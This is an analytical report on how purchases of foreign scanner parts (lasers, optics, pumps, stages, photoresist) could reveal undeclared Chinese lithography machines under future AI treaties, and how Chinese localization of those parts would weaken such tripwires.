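# Detecting Undeclared Chinese Lithography Machines as Their Parts Are Made at Home

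## Lithography scanners, their parts and the problem of undeclared machines

A lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc that a chipmaker later cuts into chips. Scanners are among the most expensive machines in a chip factory (a fab) and among the hardest to build. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the advanced ones and is the only company that sells those that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This concentration interests researchers who design international limits on AI. Fabs need advanced scanners to make advanced AI chips, so a full list of the machines, with the location and use of each, would limit how many chips anyone could make unnoticed.

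The usefulness of such a list, called a scanner register, depends on how complete it is. Chinese companies are trying to build their own scanners, and an undeclared scanner, one its owner kept off the list, could print chips that no inspector counted. But a scanner needs lasers, mirrors, precision stages, vacuum pumps and light-sensitive chemicals, and the leading makers of these are mostly German, Japanese, American, British or Dutch. Buying from them leaves traces, though how long that remains true depends on how fast Chinese firms learn to make the parts themselves.

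### How a scanner prints a chip

VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, likens lithography to developing a photograph. Light carries the circuit pattern from a plate (the mask, or reticle) to a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist. The pattern on the mask is four times larger than the one on the chip, and the optics shrink it. The machine prints the pattern on one patch of the wafer after another until the wafer is full. According to ASML, a chip is built up in layers over 100 or more such rounds, with the best scanners printing the finest layers and older machines printing the rest.

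The smallest feature that a scanner can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ combines everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from below 1 to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. Their smallest feature is about 38 nanometres, by the figures in ASML's *Light and lasers*. This gives a k₁ of 0.27, which leaves almost no room to lower it further. EUV scanners use a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, so they can print 13-nanometre features even though their standard optics have a numerical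 aperture of only 0.33, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The newest model, "high-NA" EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55, which at the same k₁ gives features of about 8 nanometres.

A fab can get past the 38-nanometre limit on an immersion scanner by splitting a dense layer into several sparser patterns and printing them one after another. This is called multiple patterning, and it takes more machine time and spoils more chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV. (The 7 nanometres is the name of a chip generation and no longer the size of anything on the chip.) Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC still makes these chips with foreign tools it acquired before export controls. A register that covered only EUV would therefore miss the machines that make China's best chips.

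### From the light source to the wafer

A scanner's laser either produces the light or supplies the energy to make it. In an immersion scanner, argon and fluorine atoms inside the laser briefly join and emit light at 193 nanometres. The established makers of these lasers are Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, and Gigaphoton of Japan. In an EUV scanner, a generator shoots out droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns across, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, which emits EUV light. According to ASML, this happens 50,000 times a second. Trumpf of Germany makes the laser, and Cymer makes the light source that it drives.

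The optics carry the light to the mask and then focus the shrunken pattern on the wafer. An immersion scanner uses lenses, in an assembly more than 1.2 metres tall that weighs over a tonne. Glass absorbs EUV light, so EUV scanners use mirrors, each with more than 100 thin layers. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, ASML says, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, according to the online reference *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, and the projection optics contain six to eight of them. Six mirrors therefore pass about 12 percent of the light, and eight pass about 6 percent. The mask is also a mirror and absorbs some of the light. These losses are one reason the light source has to be so powerful. Zeiss of Germany has supplied the optics for ASML's scanners since the late 1980s. It told Nikkei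 Asia that the optical system of a high-NA machine has around 65,000 parts and takes a year to produce.

Vacuum pumps matter mainly in EUV, because air absorbs EUV light. They keep the chamber nearly empty while gas flows through it. Some of that gas is hydrogen, which reacts with stray tin from the plasma to form stannane, a gas that the pumps remove before it can foul the mirrors. With this cleaning, the mirror nearest the plasma typically lasts more than a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The established pump makers are Edwards (British, Swedish-owned), Ebara (Japanese) and Pfeiffer (German).

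The stage holds the wafer and moves it under the light. A second stage moves the mask in the opposite direction, and the two must stay synchronised to the nanometre while they accelerate at 5 g and 15 g, as ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* describes. In a high-NA machine, the control system checks and corrects the wafer's position 20,000 times a second. VDL of the Netherlands is the main outside supplier. Berliner Glas, a German firm that also makes wafer-handling parts, now belongs to ASML.

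Photoresist records the pattern. Light changes its chemistry, and a developer then washes part of it away. VerWey lists JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo of Japan among the suppliers of EUV photoresist, along with DuPont and a few other American firms. Resist is a consumable, not a part of the machine, so the fab has to keep buying it for as long as it runs the scanner.

### Why AI agreements look to scanners

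Chips are hard to track once they leave the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. EUV scanners are easier to track. They number in the hundreds, and each weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The newest cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

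ASML, Nikon and Canon are the only established producers of lithography machines for chips, and of the three, only ASML sells EUV scanners. Written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described ASML as almost the only maker of immersion DUV scanners as well. In trade policy terms, scanners are a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that withholding it stops or slows the buyer.

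All of the most advanced AI chips contain parts printed with EUV, as VerWey notes. SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have made some AI chips with immersion DUV instead, but their output is a fraction of what the US-led industry produces, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). So a country without EUV can make some good AI chips, but slowly and at high cost. That shortfall matters a great deal for an agreement that limits total computing power, and it would shrink if the country secretly acquired more scanners of either kind.

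### What the published proposals ask for

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways of checking compliance, including fab inspections. Inspectors who find an EUV scanner know what class of chip the fab can make. They can put an upper limit on its output by counting the scanners or measuring the floor space. They could also take half-finished chips off the line to check for any controls the agreement prescribes. The paper pairs each method with a way to evade it. A country could evade fab inspections by concealing manufacturing capacity, and customs records by making the chips locally.

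Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips, so new chips are comparatively easy to track. They think that also tracking critical equipment, including EUV scanners, would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years". This is a strong claim, because they assume an adversary state prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion. However, they say the method depends on whether other ways of making chips become viable, and they worry that highly capable AI systems could help to develop one.

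The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, an international technical body would monitor fabs and "key inputs" to chipmaking, track every new AI chip to a declared data centre, and ensure that no unmonitored supply chain emerged. Fabs that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, which expressly includes lithography equipment, would need the consent of an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is obsolete in a few years, while a machine can keep making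 chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

All this assumes that the supply chain is narrow and technical, and so "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", as the notes to Article VI state. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same sentence without qualification. The 2025 text adds that China has an emerging domestic supply chain which already produces some notable AI chips, and concludes that monitoring *existing* production still looks feasible. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the chain would be hard to copy in secret. Secret copying is hard while the copier has to buy from the same few firms as everyone else, and localization, the replacement of imported parts with ones made in China, gradually removes that need.

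*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published proposal to a scanner register. The proposal is for an international list of regulated equipment and components, with compulsory declarations, tamper-resistant records of every transfer, tags on physical parts, and inspections of suppliers as well as fabs. Suggested entries include EUV scanners, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers and specialty photoresists. The list therefore covers components as well as whole machines, which finding a hidden scanner would require. But the optics and lasers given as examples come from incumbent suppliers, so a Chinese laser in a Chinese scanner would have to be added separately.

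Most other proposals pay equipment less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven included a registry of chip locations, three included fab inspections, and two included export controls on fab equipment. None of their categories is a register of scanners, although they recommend tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

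### Machines that ASML did not make

The obvious starting point for a register is ASML's records. The company knows who bought each scanner and where its engineers installed it, and it services many of the machines for years. Nikon and Canon could supply the same information for theirs. Inspectors would then check the list against the machines they found in the fabs. This would work well for nearly every advanced scanner in use today but would miss any built by other manufacturers.

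Chinese-made scanners are not very good at present. Those from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the oldest Chinese maker, are suitable for 90-nanometre chips, which are used in home appliances. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia of seeing one of these scanners still not working properly after a year at a customer's plant. A more serious effort joins Huawei with two younger companies, SiCarrier and Shanghai Yuliangsheng. According to people with knowledge of the work, they are developing an immersion DUV scanner first and want to build an EUV scanner after that; a prototype EUV machine already exists in Shenzhen. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. Equipping the fab is part of that complexity, and a domestic source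 of scanners would make it easier.

None of these efforts breaks an international rule. No agreement of the kind that these papers describe is in force, no scanner register exists, and a Chinese company is free to build any scanner it can. "Undeclared" refers to a machine's status under a future agreement, not to the legality of current work. American and Dutch export controls do restrict what ASML may ship to China. They have kept EUV scanners out since 2019, when US pressure stopped the first delivery to SMIC, and they now require a licence for immersion DUV scanners too. These controls apply to the seller, so they give nobody a right to inspect a Chinese workshop and do not require its owner to report what it makes. There is also disagreement over whether ASML's sales should be used to influence how AI is developed. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven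 (2026) rejects a Dutch proposal to sell advanced scanners only to organizations that develop AI safely and under democratic control, and argues that only international agreements can set meaningful limits.

Under such an agreement, inspectors looking for a domestically built scanner would have no record of its sale, but they might have records of its parts. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV scanner itself and, according to VerWey, has 5,000 suppliers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. A secret program would have to master all of these fields at once or buy what it could not make. Watching its suppliers would help only if an outsider could tell its orders from those of the many Chinese companies that buy lasers, pumps and resist for ordinary reasons.

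## What makes a purchase a warning sign

A procurement tripwire is a purchase that a hidden program must make and an outside observer can notice and interpret. An item can serve as a tripwire if four conditions hold.

- The program needs the item. A scanner cannot work without a light source, but its builder may be able to choose among several kinds of pump or sensor.
- The program has to buy it abroad. Once a Chinese firm sells a version that is good enough, the order never has to cross a border.
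- The purchase leaves a record, and the record reaches someone who is looking for it. An invoice that stays in the seller's files is no help.
- Few innocent buyers want the same thing.

A purchase is a stronger warning sign when fewer buyers have an innocent use for the product. Every Chinese fab with an immersion scanner needs photoresist for 193-nanometre light, so an order for it is not suspicious. An order for EUV resist is more suspicious because ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China. Apart from research laboratories, the most obvious customer for the resist there is somebody developing an EUV scanner.

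### Stopping a sale and noticing one

A tripwire gives a monitor information only if a buyer tries to get a rare part, while a chokepoint lets a government deny the buyer that part. People easily confuse the two because the same rare parts come up in discussions of both.

A precision stage that a European firm may sell to anyone in China is not a chokepoint, because buyers there can get it. But the firm's books show the model, the buyer, the delivery address and perhaps the dates on which its engineers went to install it. If the monitor can see those books, and hardly anyone except scanner builders wants that model, the stage is a good tripwire.

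If every supplier country has banned exports of a mirror to China, the ban has probably delayed the program and raised its costs, but it has also removed the honest paperwork. When a broker smuggles one in, the customs form describes something else and may name a shell company. A monitor will learn of the sale only if somebody talks, an officer opens the crate, or the maker traces a missing unit. Even then, the sale is weaker evidence of an undeclared machine than it seems, because US rules bar many Chinese fabs and toolmakers from buying American equipment, and a firm might smuggle parts just to keep a known production line running.

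A ban that worked perfectly would leave no purchases to notice, and it might also speed up development of a Chinese substitute. For monitoring alone, the best arrangement is to allow sales and keep detailed records, or to require licences, with officials reading every order and refusing only some. Governments that want to slow China's chip industry will often prefer the ban.

### What customs data cover

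Customs declarations are the broadest trade record, since every legal import should have one, but the published figures are only totals by product code, country and month. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) tracked China's purchases with six codes from the Harmonized System, the international list of tariff codes. Four (8486.10, 8486.20, 8486.40 and 8486.90) belong to the heading for chipmaking machines, and two (9030.82 and 9031.41) cover instruments for testing and inspecting chips and wafers.

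These codes identify whole scanners fairly well. China's own tariff subdivides the codes and gives lithography machines two separate lines, so David and Stewart could see that lithography drove most of the growth in imports in 2023. Parts are much harder to identify because code 8486.90 is a catch-all for parts and accessories, which groups a scanner stage with components for etching machines and flat-panel display equipment. Some of the six codes also cover machines for making solar panels.

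None of the six is a code for pumps, lasers or photoresist. The Harmonized System puts vacuum pumps under 8414.10, lasers other than laser diodes under 9013.20, and photoresist under heading 3707, which covers photographic chemicals. All three include goods used far outside the chip industry. For example, a vacuum pump for a food-packaging line and one for an EUV chamber both fall under 8414.10.

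Individual purchases are also hard to spot in import totals. According to *Dominance by Design* (Stewart, 2025), China imported $42.5 billion of goods under the six codes in 2023, and its equipment imports reached a new record in 2024. A complete $400 million scanner would make up less than 1 percent of the 2023 total, and the foreign parts in a Chinese-built one would make up even less.

The figures also do not always show where goods were made. Singapore reported exporting $9.0 billion of this equipment to China in 2023, while China reported importing only $6.9 billion from Singapore. David and Stewart take the gap as a sign that some of the goods were made elsewhere and re-exported from Singapore.

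Customs data can be more informative about where goods go within China. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds that equipment imports are increasingly concentrated in places with major fabs, such as Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. A cluster of imports far from any known fab would therefore stand out. But the known prototype EUV machine is in Shenzhen, in Guangdong, where a few more shipments would not.

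The individual declarations behind these totals are much more useful because they name the exporter and the importer. Governments do not usually publish them, so an agreement would have to give the monitor access to them.

### Component sales that needed no licence

An export licence application contains more information than a customs code. The exporter has to identify the item, the buyer and the intended use, and an official reads all this before anything ships. But exporters apply only when the law requires a licence, and it did not require one for many scanner parts.

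A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on this gap in November 2025. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) compared the American rules with those of allied countries. The United States had banned exports of certain advanced tools, and of sophisticated components "specially designed" for them, to all of China. It had also put most Chinese toolmakers on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations, so American firms could not sell them ordinary components either.

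The allies had copied only part of this. They restricted components specially designed for the tools they controlled across all of China, but they did not restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers as such. On this account, a Japanese or German firm could sell a general-purpose laser, pump or stage to a Chinese scanner builder without asking its government. McGuire adds that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subcomponent systems, and that toolmakers often design machines to accept competing vendors' parts. A Chinese builder that lost an American supplier could turn to a Japanese one without any licensing office having a record of the order.

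Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the same hearing that American and allied firms may sell China some subcomponents even of EUV scanners, but did not name any. This is compatible with McGuire's claim if the parts also have other uses and so do not count as specially designed. McGuire's claim that allies have no other restrictions on components is probably slightly too broad. Japan's general export-control list, for instance, covers some laser oscillators, and Japan revised their specifications in late 2025 (Thomson Reuters, *JP updates export control regulations*).

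The gap seems to have lasted through 2026. In a February letter reported by India Weekly, senior members of Congress from both parties were still urging the US government to press allies for country-wide controls on "subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". Later in the year, TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* found that the American, Dutch and Japanese equipment lists and definitions of restricted buyers still differed. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would push allies to align their controls, remained a proposal in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

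The published rules may understate how much the Netherlands and Japan restrict their toolmakers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that both governments have taken significant and often discreet steps to do so. But the steps it describes concern the supply and servicing of advanced Chinese fabs, rather than the component sales to Chinese toolmakers that a scanner program would depend on.

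### What suppliers and inspectors can add

Where no licence exists, the seller may be the only party outside China that knows who bought a part. A laser maker, for example, hears from a new customer months before anything ships, when the customer asks about wavelength, pulse rate and spare parts. It may notice that the customer refuses to name the site, or wants a combination of specifications that only a scanner would need. Such an enquiry can be informative even if no sale follows.

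Sellers' records, at least for whole machines, contain information about customers that can't be worked out from tariff codes. For example, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that state-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of the major toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024. McGuire also cites its finding that five fabs under comprehensive US controls were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024.

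Suppliers have a financial interest in not questioning orders, though. By McGuire's figures, the major toolmakers earn about 40 percent of their revenue in China. The name on an order can also mislead suppliers. McGuire describes one company, GTX Semiconductor, as a "cut out" set up to get around the restrictions on its parent organization.

A legal duty for makers of scanner parts to investigate their customers and report odd enquiries would give a monitor a steady source of information that it now lacks. The United States created a similar duty to investigate for advanced chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to look into their customers, including who owns them.

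In an end-use check, an official visits the buyer after delivery to see whether the part is at the location listed in the paperwork and is being used as the buyer promised. Buyers may not keep those promises. The Dutch government allowed ASML to sell one model of immersion scanner, the NXT:1980i, to certain Chinese firms for making older chips. Ball testified that those firms then stockpiled the machines or diverted them to more advanced production lines.

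Checks of this kind need the host country's consent. In the February 2026 letter, members of Congress argued that verification becomes limited once equipment is inside China, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). The checks also need staff. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that Representative Julie Johnson worried at the November 2025 hearing that turnover had left the US export-control agency under-resourced. At the same hearing, McGuire asked Congress to give the agency more money.

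### Baker's proposal to monitor fab suppliers

These records were developed for taxes and export controls, not for finding secret factories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers what a treaty could add. An appendix describes how inspectors might verify a country's declared stock of AI chips, mostly with methods that have precedents in nuclear arms control. To detect undeclared fabs, they would use satellites to look for secret construction, monitor fab suppliers' sales, and inspect suspicious sites at short notice. Baker stresses that this is a demonstration that such a system could be built from familiar methods, not a policy recommendation.

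Inspectors monitoring sales would look for *undeclared* purchases of chipmaking machines and materials. If every legitimate fab has to declare what it buys, inspectors can match suppliers' sales against the declarations and investigate the sales that no fab declared. This is better than searching trade data for anything odd, because matching rules out most innocent buyers. Even the purchase of a fairly common item can then be a warning sign. In the measure against undeclared fabs, Baker mentions only materials and whole machines, but the same matching would work for lasers, mirrors and stages if toolmakers also had to declare their purchases.

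The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by requiring Iran to notify the United Nations Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get approval for them. Under a rule like that, any purchase outside the approved channel is a breach, whatever the buyer meant to do with the goods. But the channel covered only international trade, so a similar rule for scanners would miss a laser that one Chinese company sold to another.

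Baker's account of Syria shows how purchase records can contradict a buyer's explanation. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, between 2002 and 2006. Syria told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The buyer also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

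Barite has many ordinary buyers, so the purchase alone would have meant little. The conflicting explanations and the timing made it incriminating. But Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the site only after Israel had bombed it, so the barite supported an existing suspicion.

The wider nuclear record is similar. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran), tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigation began. In the fourth, Iraq, the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War. Intelligence agencies do monitor nuclear-related trade, through informants, intercepted shipments and information from other agencies, but Baker does not report how many of the tips began with a purchase. Baker regards such evidence as suggestive rather than decisive, so a tripwire is a reason to ask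 for an inspection, which then has to supply the proof.

### Illustration: what one purchase is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a purchase should change a monitor's mind:

odds after the purchase = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the purchase if there is a hidden program, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. All the numbers below are invented.

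Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden scanner program, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then sees a purchase that is 20 times as likely with such a program as without one. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to 20 ÷ 29, or about 69 percent. If the purchase is only 1.1 times as likely with a program, the odds become 1.1 to 9 and the probability rises to about 11 percent. An order for an ordinary vacuum pump is probably closer to this second case. Ten such orders would raise the probability only to about 22 percent, even if each were independent of the others.

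The result also depends on the starting probability. A government that began at 1 percent would reach only 17 percent on the same 20-to-1 evidence. Two parties to an agreement could therefore see the same invoice and reasonably disagree about whether it justified an inspection.

The absence of a purchase is also evidence. Suppose a hidden program has a 60 percent chance of making a purchase that the monitor sees, and the monitor has a 3 percent chance of seeing such a purchase if there is no program. The ratio is 20, as before. If the monitor sees no purchase, its estimate falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent. Now suppose the program can get most of what it needs from Chinese suppliers, so its chance of making a visible purchase drops to 6 percent. The ratio is then only 2. Seeing a purchase raises the estimate to just 18 percent, and seeing none leaves it at about 10 percent.

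This assumes that innocent buyers keep importing. If they too switch to Chinese suppliers, and the chance of an innocent purchase falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, the ratio returns to 20. The few remaining foreign orders are then as suspicious as before, though an absence of orders is still very weak evidence that no scanner is being built. The effect of localization therefore depends partly on who switches first. A Chinese part that is good enough for ordinary factories but not for a scanner could even make the remaining imports more revealing, because many innocent buyers would stop importing while the scanner builder still had to.

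### Illustration: several tripwires at once

A scanner program needs many parts, and the monitor may have to notice only one of the purchases. If each tripwire has a 30 percent chance (again an invented figure) of catching the program, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* tripwires works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 30 percent for one tripwire, 51 percent for two and 83 percent for five, so several mediocre tripwires can together give a good chance of detection.

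Real tripwires are not independent. One purchasing office may handle all the orders, and if it is good at hiding the laser, it will be good at hiding the mirrors. The parts may travel by the same route through the same broker. A single understaffed agency may also be responsible for noticing all the orders.

Suppose half of all hidden programs are careful and half are careless, and each tripwire has a 5 percent chance of catching a careful program and a 55 percent chance of catching a careless one. The average chance is still 30 percent. In the extreme case, the tripwires all succeed or fail together, so five catch no more programs than one.

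| Number of tripwires | Independent | Half of programs careful, half careless | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% | 30% |

In the middle case, five tripwires catch almost every careless program but only 23 percent of the careful ones, which presumably should worry a monitor most. Losing tripwires also reduces detection less when they are correlated, because each extra one adds less. Going from five to two lowers the chance of detection by 32 percentage points if they are independent, but by only about 15 in the middle case.

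Two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, together raise a 10 percent estimate to about 98 percent. But an innocent laboratory setting up a laser experiment may order a laser and precision mirrors in the same month. If the second order follows automatically from the first, it adds no evidence, and the estimate stays at 69 percent, where the first alarm put it. A monitor therefore gains most from tripwires that would fail for different reasons, such as a German laser maker's record of enquiries and a Japanese chemical firm's repeat sales of resist, and much less from five lines in the same customs database.

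## What it means for a part to be localized

Foreign purchases of a part can reveal a hidden scanner only until its builder can get the same part from a Chinese firm. Journalists often report that this has happened as soon as one Chinese version exists, which can be years too early. A part goes through roughly five stages between its first laboratory version and full independence from foreign suppliers.

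| Stage | What Chinese firms can do | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Make a part that works on a test bench | The part itself |
| Prototype | Make a part that works in a trial scanner | The part, for most machines |
| Qualified | Make a part that a chipmaker or toolmaker accepts for production | The part, whenever Chinese output falls short, and many spares |
| Volume | Make enough for every scanner in the program, with spares | Materials and production machines for the part's maker |
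| Domestic supply chain | Make those materials and production machines too | Nothing |

### Why the tripwire lasts until volume supply

A builder that has one good Chinese laser but four scanners to finish still has to buy three lasers elsewhere. This can be true even after the Chinese supplier passes a chipmaker's qualification tests, because it may still be unable to deliver on time or replace parts that wear out.

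Qualification is also slow. Besides sharp patterns, a chip factory needs a scanner to deliver steady output, few defects, accurate alignment of each layer on the last, and long periods without a breakdown, according to All About Industries, a German trade publication. Testing spoils some of the fab's wafers. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC would not really give Chinese suppliers a chance until US export controls tightened in 2023 (carried in Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025)). A tool approved for one use also has to be tested again for a harder one. Naura's etching machines were already running at 14 nanometres when SMIC began testing them on a 7-nanometre line.

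Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) shows how long the whole process can take. It built a prototype of its 90-nanometre scanner, the SSA600, in 2011, and TrendForce reports that it claimed mass production only in May 2025. Even that claim may overstate the machine's progress, since it never reached sustained commercial sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

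However, "volume" has to mean enough for the hidden program, which may be much less than enough for all of China. Suppose Chinese firms can make ten suitable lasers a year and the country's scanner builders want twenty. If the government gives a secret program first pick, that program imports nothing while the open ones import ten. Trade figures would still show foreign lasers arriving, but none of them would lead to the hidden scanner. A program that tolerates frequent breakdowns and poor yields could also use parts that no commercial chipmaker would accept. The tripwire may therefore fail for a handful of scanners earlier than the commercial market suggests.

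Once the part is available in volume, a monitor can track what its maker imports. A Chinese laser or lens maker may still buy special glass, crystals, coatings or grinding machines from abroad. These imports are usually a weaker signal, since the goods have more innocent buyers and the delivery address is the part maker's factory, not the scanner's location. But they can reveal quantities. If each lens needs one imported glass blank, and a factory has bought 30 blanks but declared only 20 lenses, inspectors can ask about the other ten. Production machines are less helpful because a factory buys them once, uses them for years, and may have bought them before any agreement existed. Once Chinese firms can make all of these things too, trade records will no longer help monitors track the part.

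### Three ways to compute a localization rate

Companies and analysts usually summarise progress as a localization rate, the Chinese share of whatever they choose to count, and that choice heavily affects the rate.

Suppose a scanner has 20,000 parts that together cost $40 million. Its builder imports the projection lens (500 parts, $12 million) and the laser (1,500 parts, $4 million) and buys everything else in China. The scanner is 90 percent domestic by part count and 60 percent domestic by value. A fab that buys it will record a Chinese machine, so it counts as 100 percent domestic in statistics on equipment purchases.

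Now suppose a Chinese firm replaces the laser. The localization rate rises to 97.5 percent by part count and 70 percent by value, but the builder still can't finish a scanner without the foreign lens. If few other buyers want that lens and its maker keeps good records, tracking its sales is still the monitor's best way to detect undeclared machines. The monitor therefore needs to know which parts are still foreign, and an average rate doesn't show that.

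Rates also depend on whether they count the components inside each part. A laser that a Chinese firm assembles around an imported chamber may count as a Chinese laser. Ownership causes a similar problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated national shares of the world equipment market from company revenues, and its data gave China and Japan 35 percent each for one type of machine that strips photoresist. Most of China's share there comes from Mattson, an American-based firm that a Beijing investor bought in 2016. This method reasonably measures Chinese commercial success, but it counts machines that Mattson ships from the United States, which still cross a border.

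CSET's data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so a secret scanner program would probably not appear in the data.

### Where the 35 percent and 18 percent come from

According to most reports, 35 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 was made in China. The share was 25 percent in 2024, and the target for 2025 was 30 percent. The 35 percent figure comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) took it from the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, which took it from the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

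Some outlets describe the number differently. Li and Gao's *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%* refers to equipment "used in 2025", and Tom's Hardware refers to equipment "in use" at Chinese fabs. The number is very unlikely to be a share of all installed equipment. Fabs keep machines for many years, and Chinese toolmakers had smaller shares of earlier purchases, so their share of installed machines should be well below their share of the latest orders.

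Independent estimates are lower. Lin and Rasgon (2026), in *China Semicap*, an annual study for the research firm Bernstein, put self-sufficiency at 21 percent in 2025. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2 percent and forecasts 39 percent by 2030. The consultancy TechInsights estimated 11.3 percent for 2024, according to Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography* (2025).

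| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% | 35% |
| Yole Group | – | 23.2% |
| Bernstein (Lin and Rasgon) | 16% | 21% |
| TechInsights | 11.3% | – |

The lower numbers look more realistic, at least by value. Deloitte China, which also uses the 35 percent figure, puts the Chinese market at $55.9 billion, according to Financial News (2026), which would mean Chinese toolmakers sold almost $20 billion of equipment at home in 2025. Naura took in about $4 billion in the first three quarters of that year, and ACM Research, a well-known maker of cleaning tools, took in about $0.9 billion for the full year. It would take many smaller firms to make up the difference. The association may be counting machines rather than their value, or including types of equipment that the others leave out.

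Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives the 18 percent for lithography alongside the 35 percent, apparently from the same association. It also gives figures of more than 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition and 25 percent for measuring tools. According to the article, most of the Chinese lithography share is in older types of machine and in tools for packaging finished chips.

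Even so, 18 percent is hard to reconcile with other data. China accounted for about a third of ASML's sales in 2025. If China bought about a third of the world's lithography equipment, and Chinese firms supplied 18 percent of that by value, they would have about 6 percent of the world market. In CSET's figures for 2024, Dutch and Japanese firms held 96 percent, which leaves at most 4 percent for Chinese firms. CSET counts packaging tools separately, which may explain the difference. In any case, the 18 percent includes few if any machines that could print advanced AI chips, so it is almost no evidence of whether a hidden program could avoid imports.

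### The 50 percent rule

An unpublished Chinese rule also requires chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. Three people familiar with the rule told Reuters in December 2025 that companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab must prove through procurement tenders that they meet it, and that the authorities usually reject applications that fall short. The authorities relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not fully available. One of the sources said the eventual aim was 100 percent.

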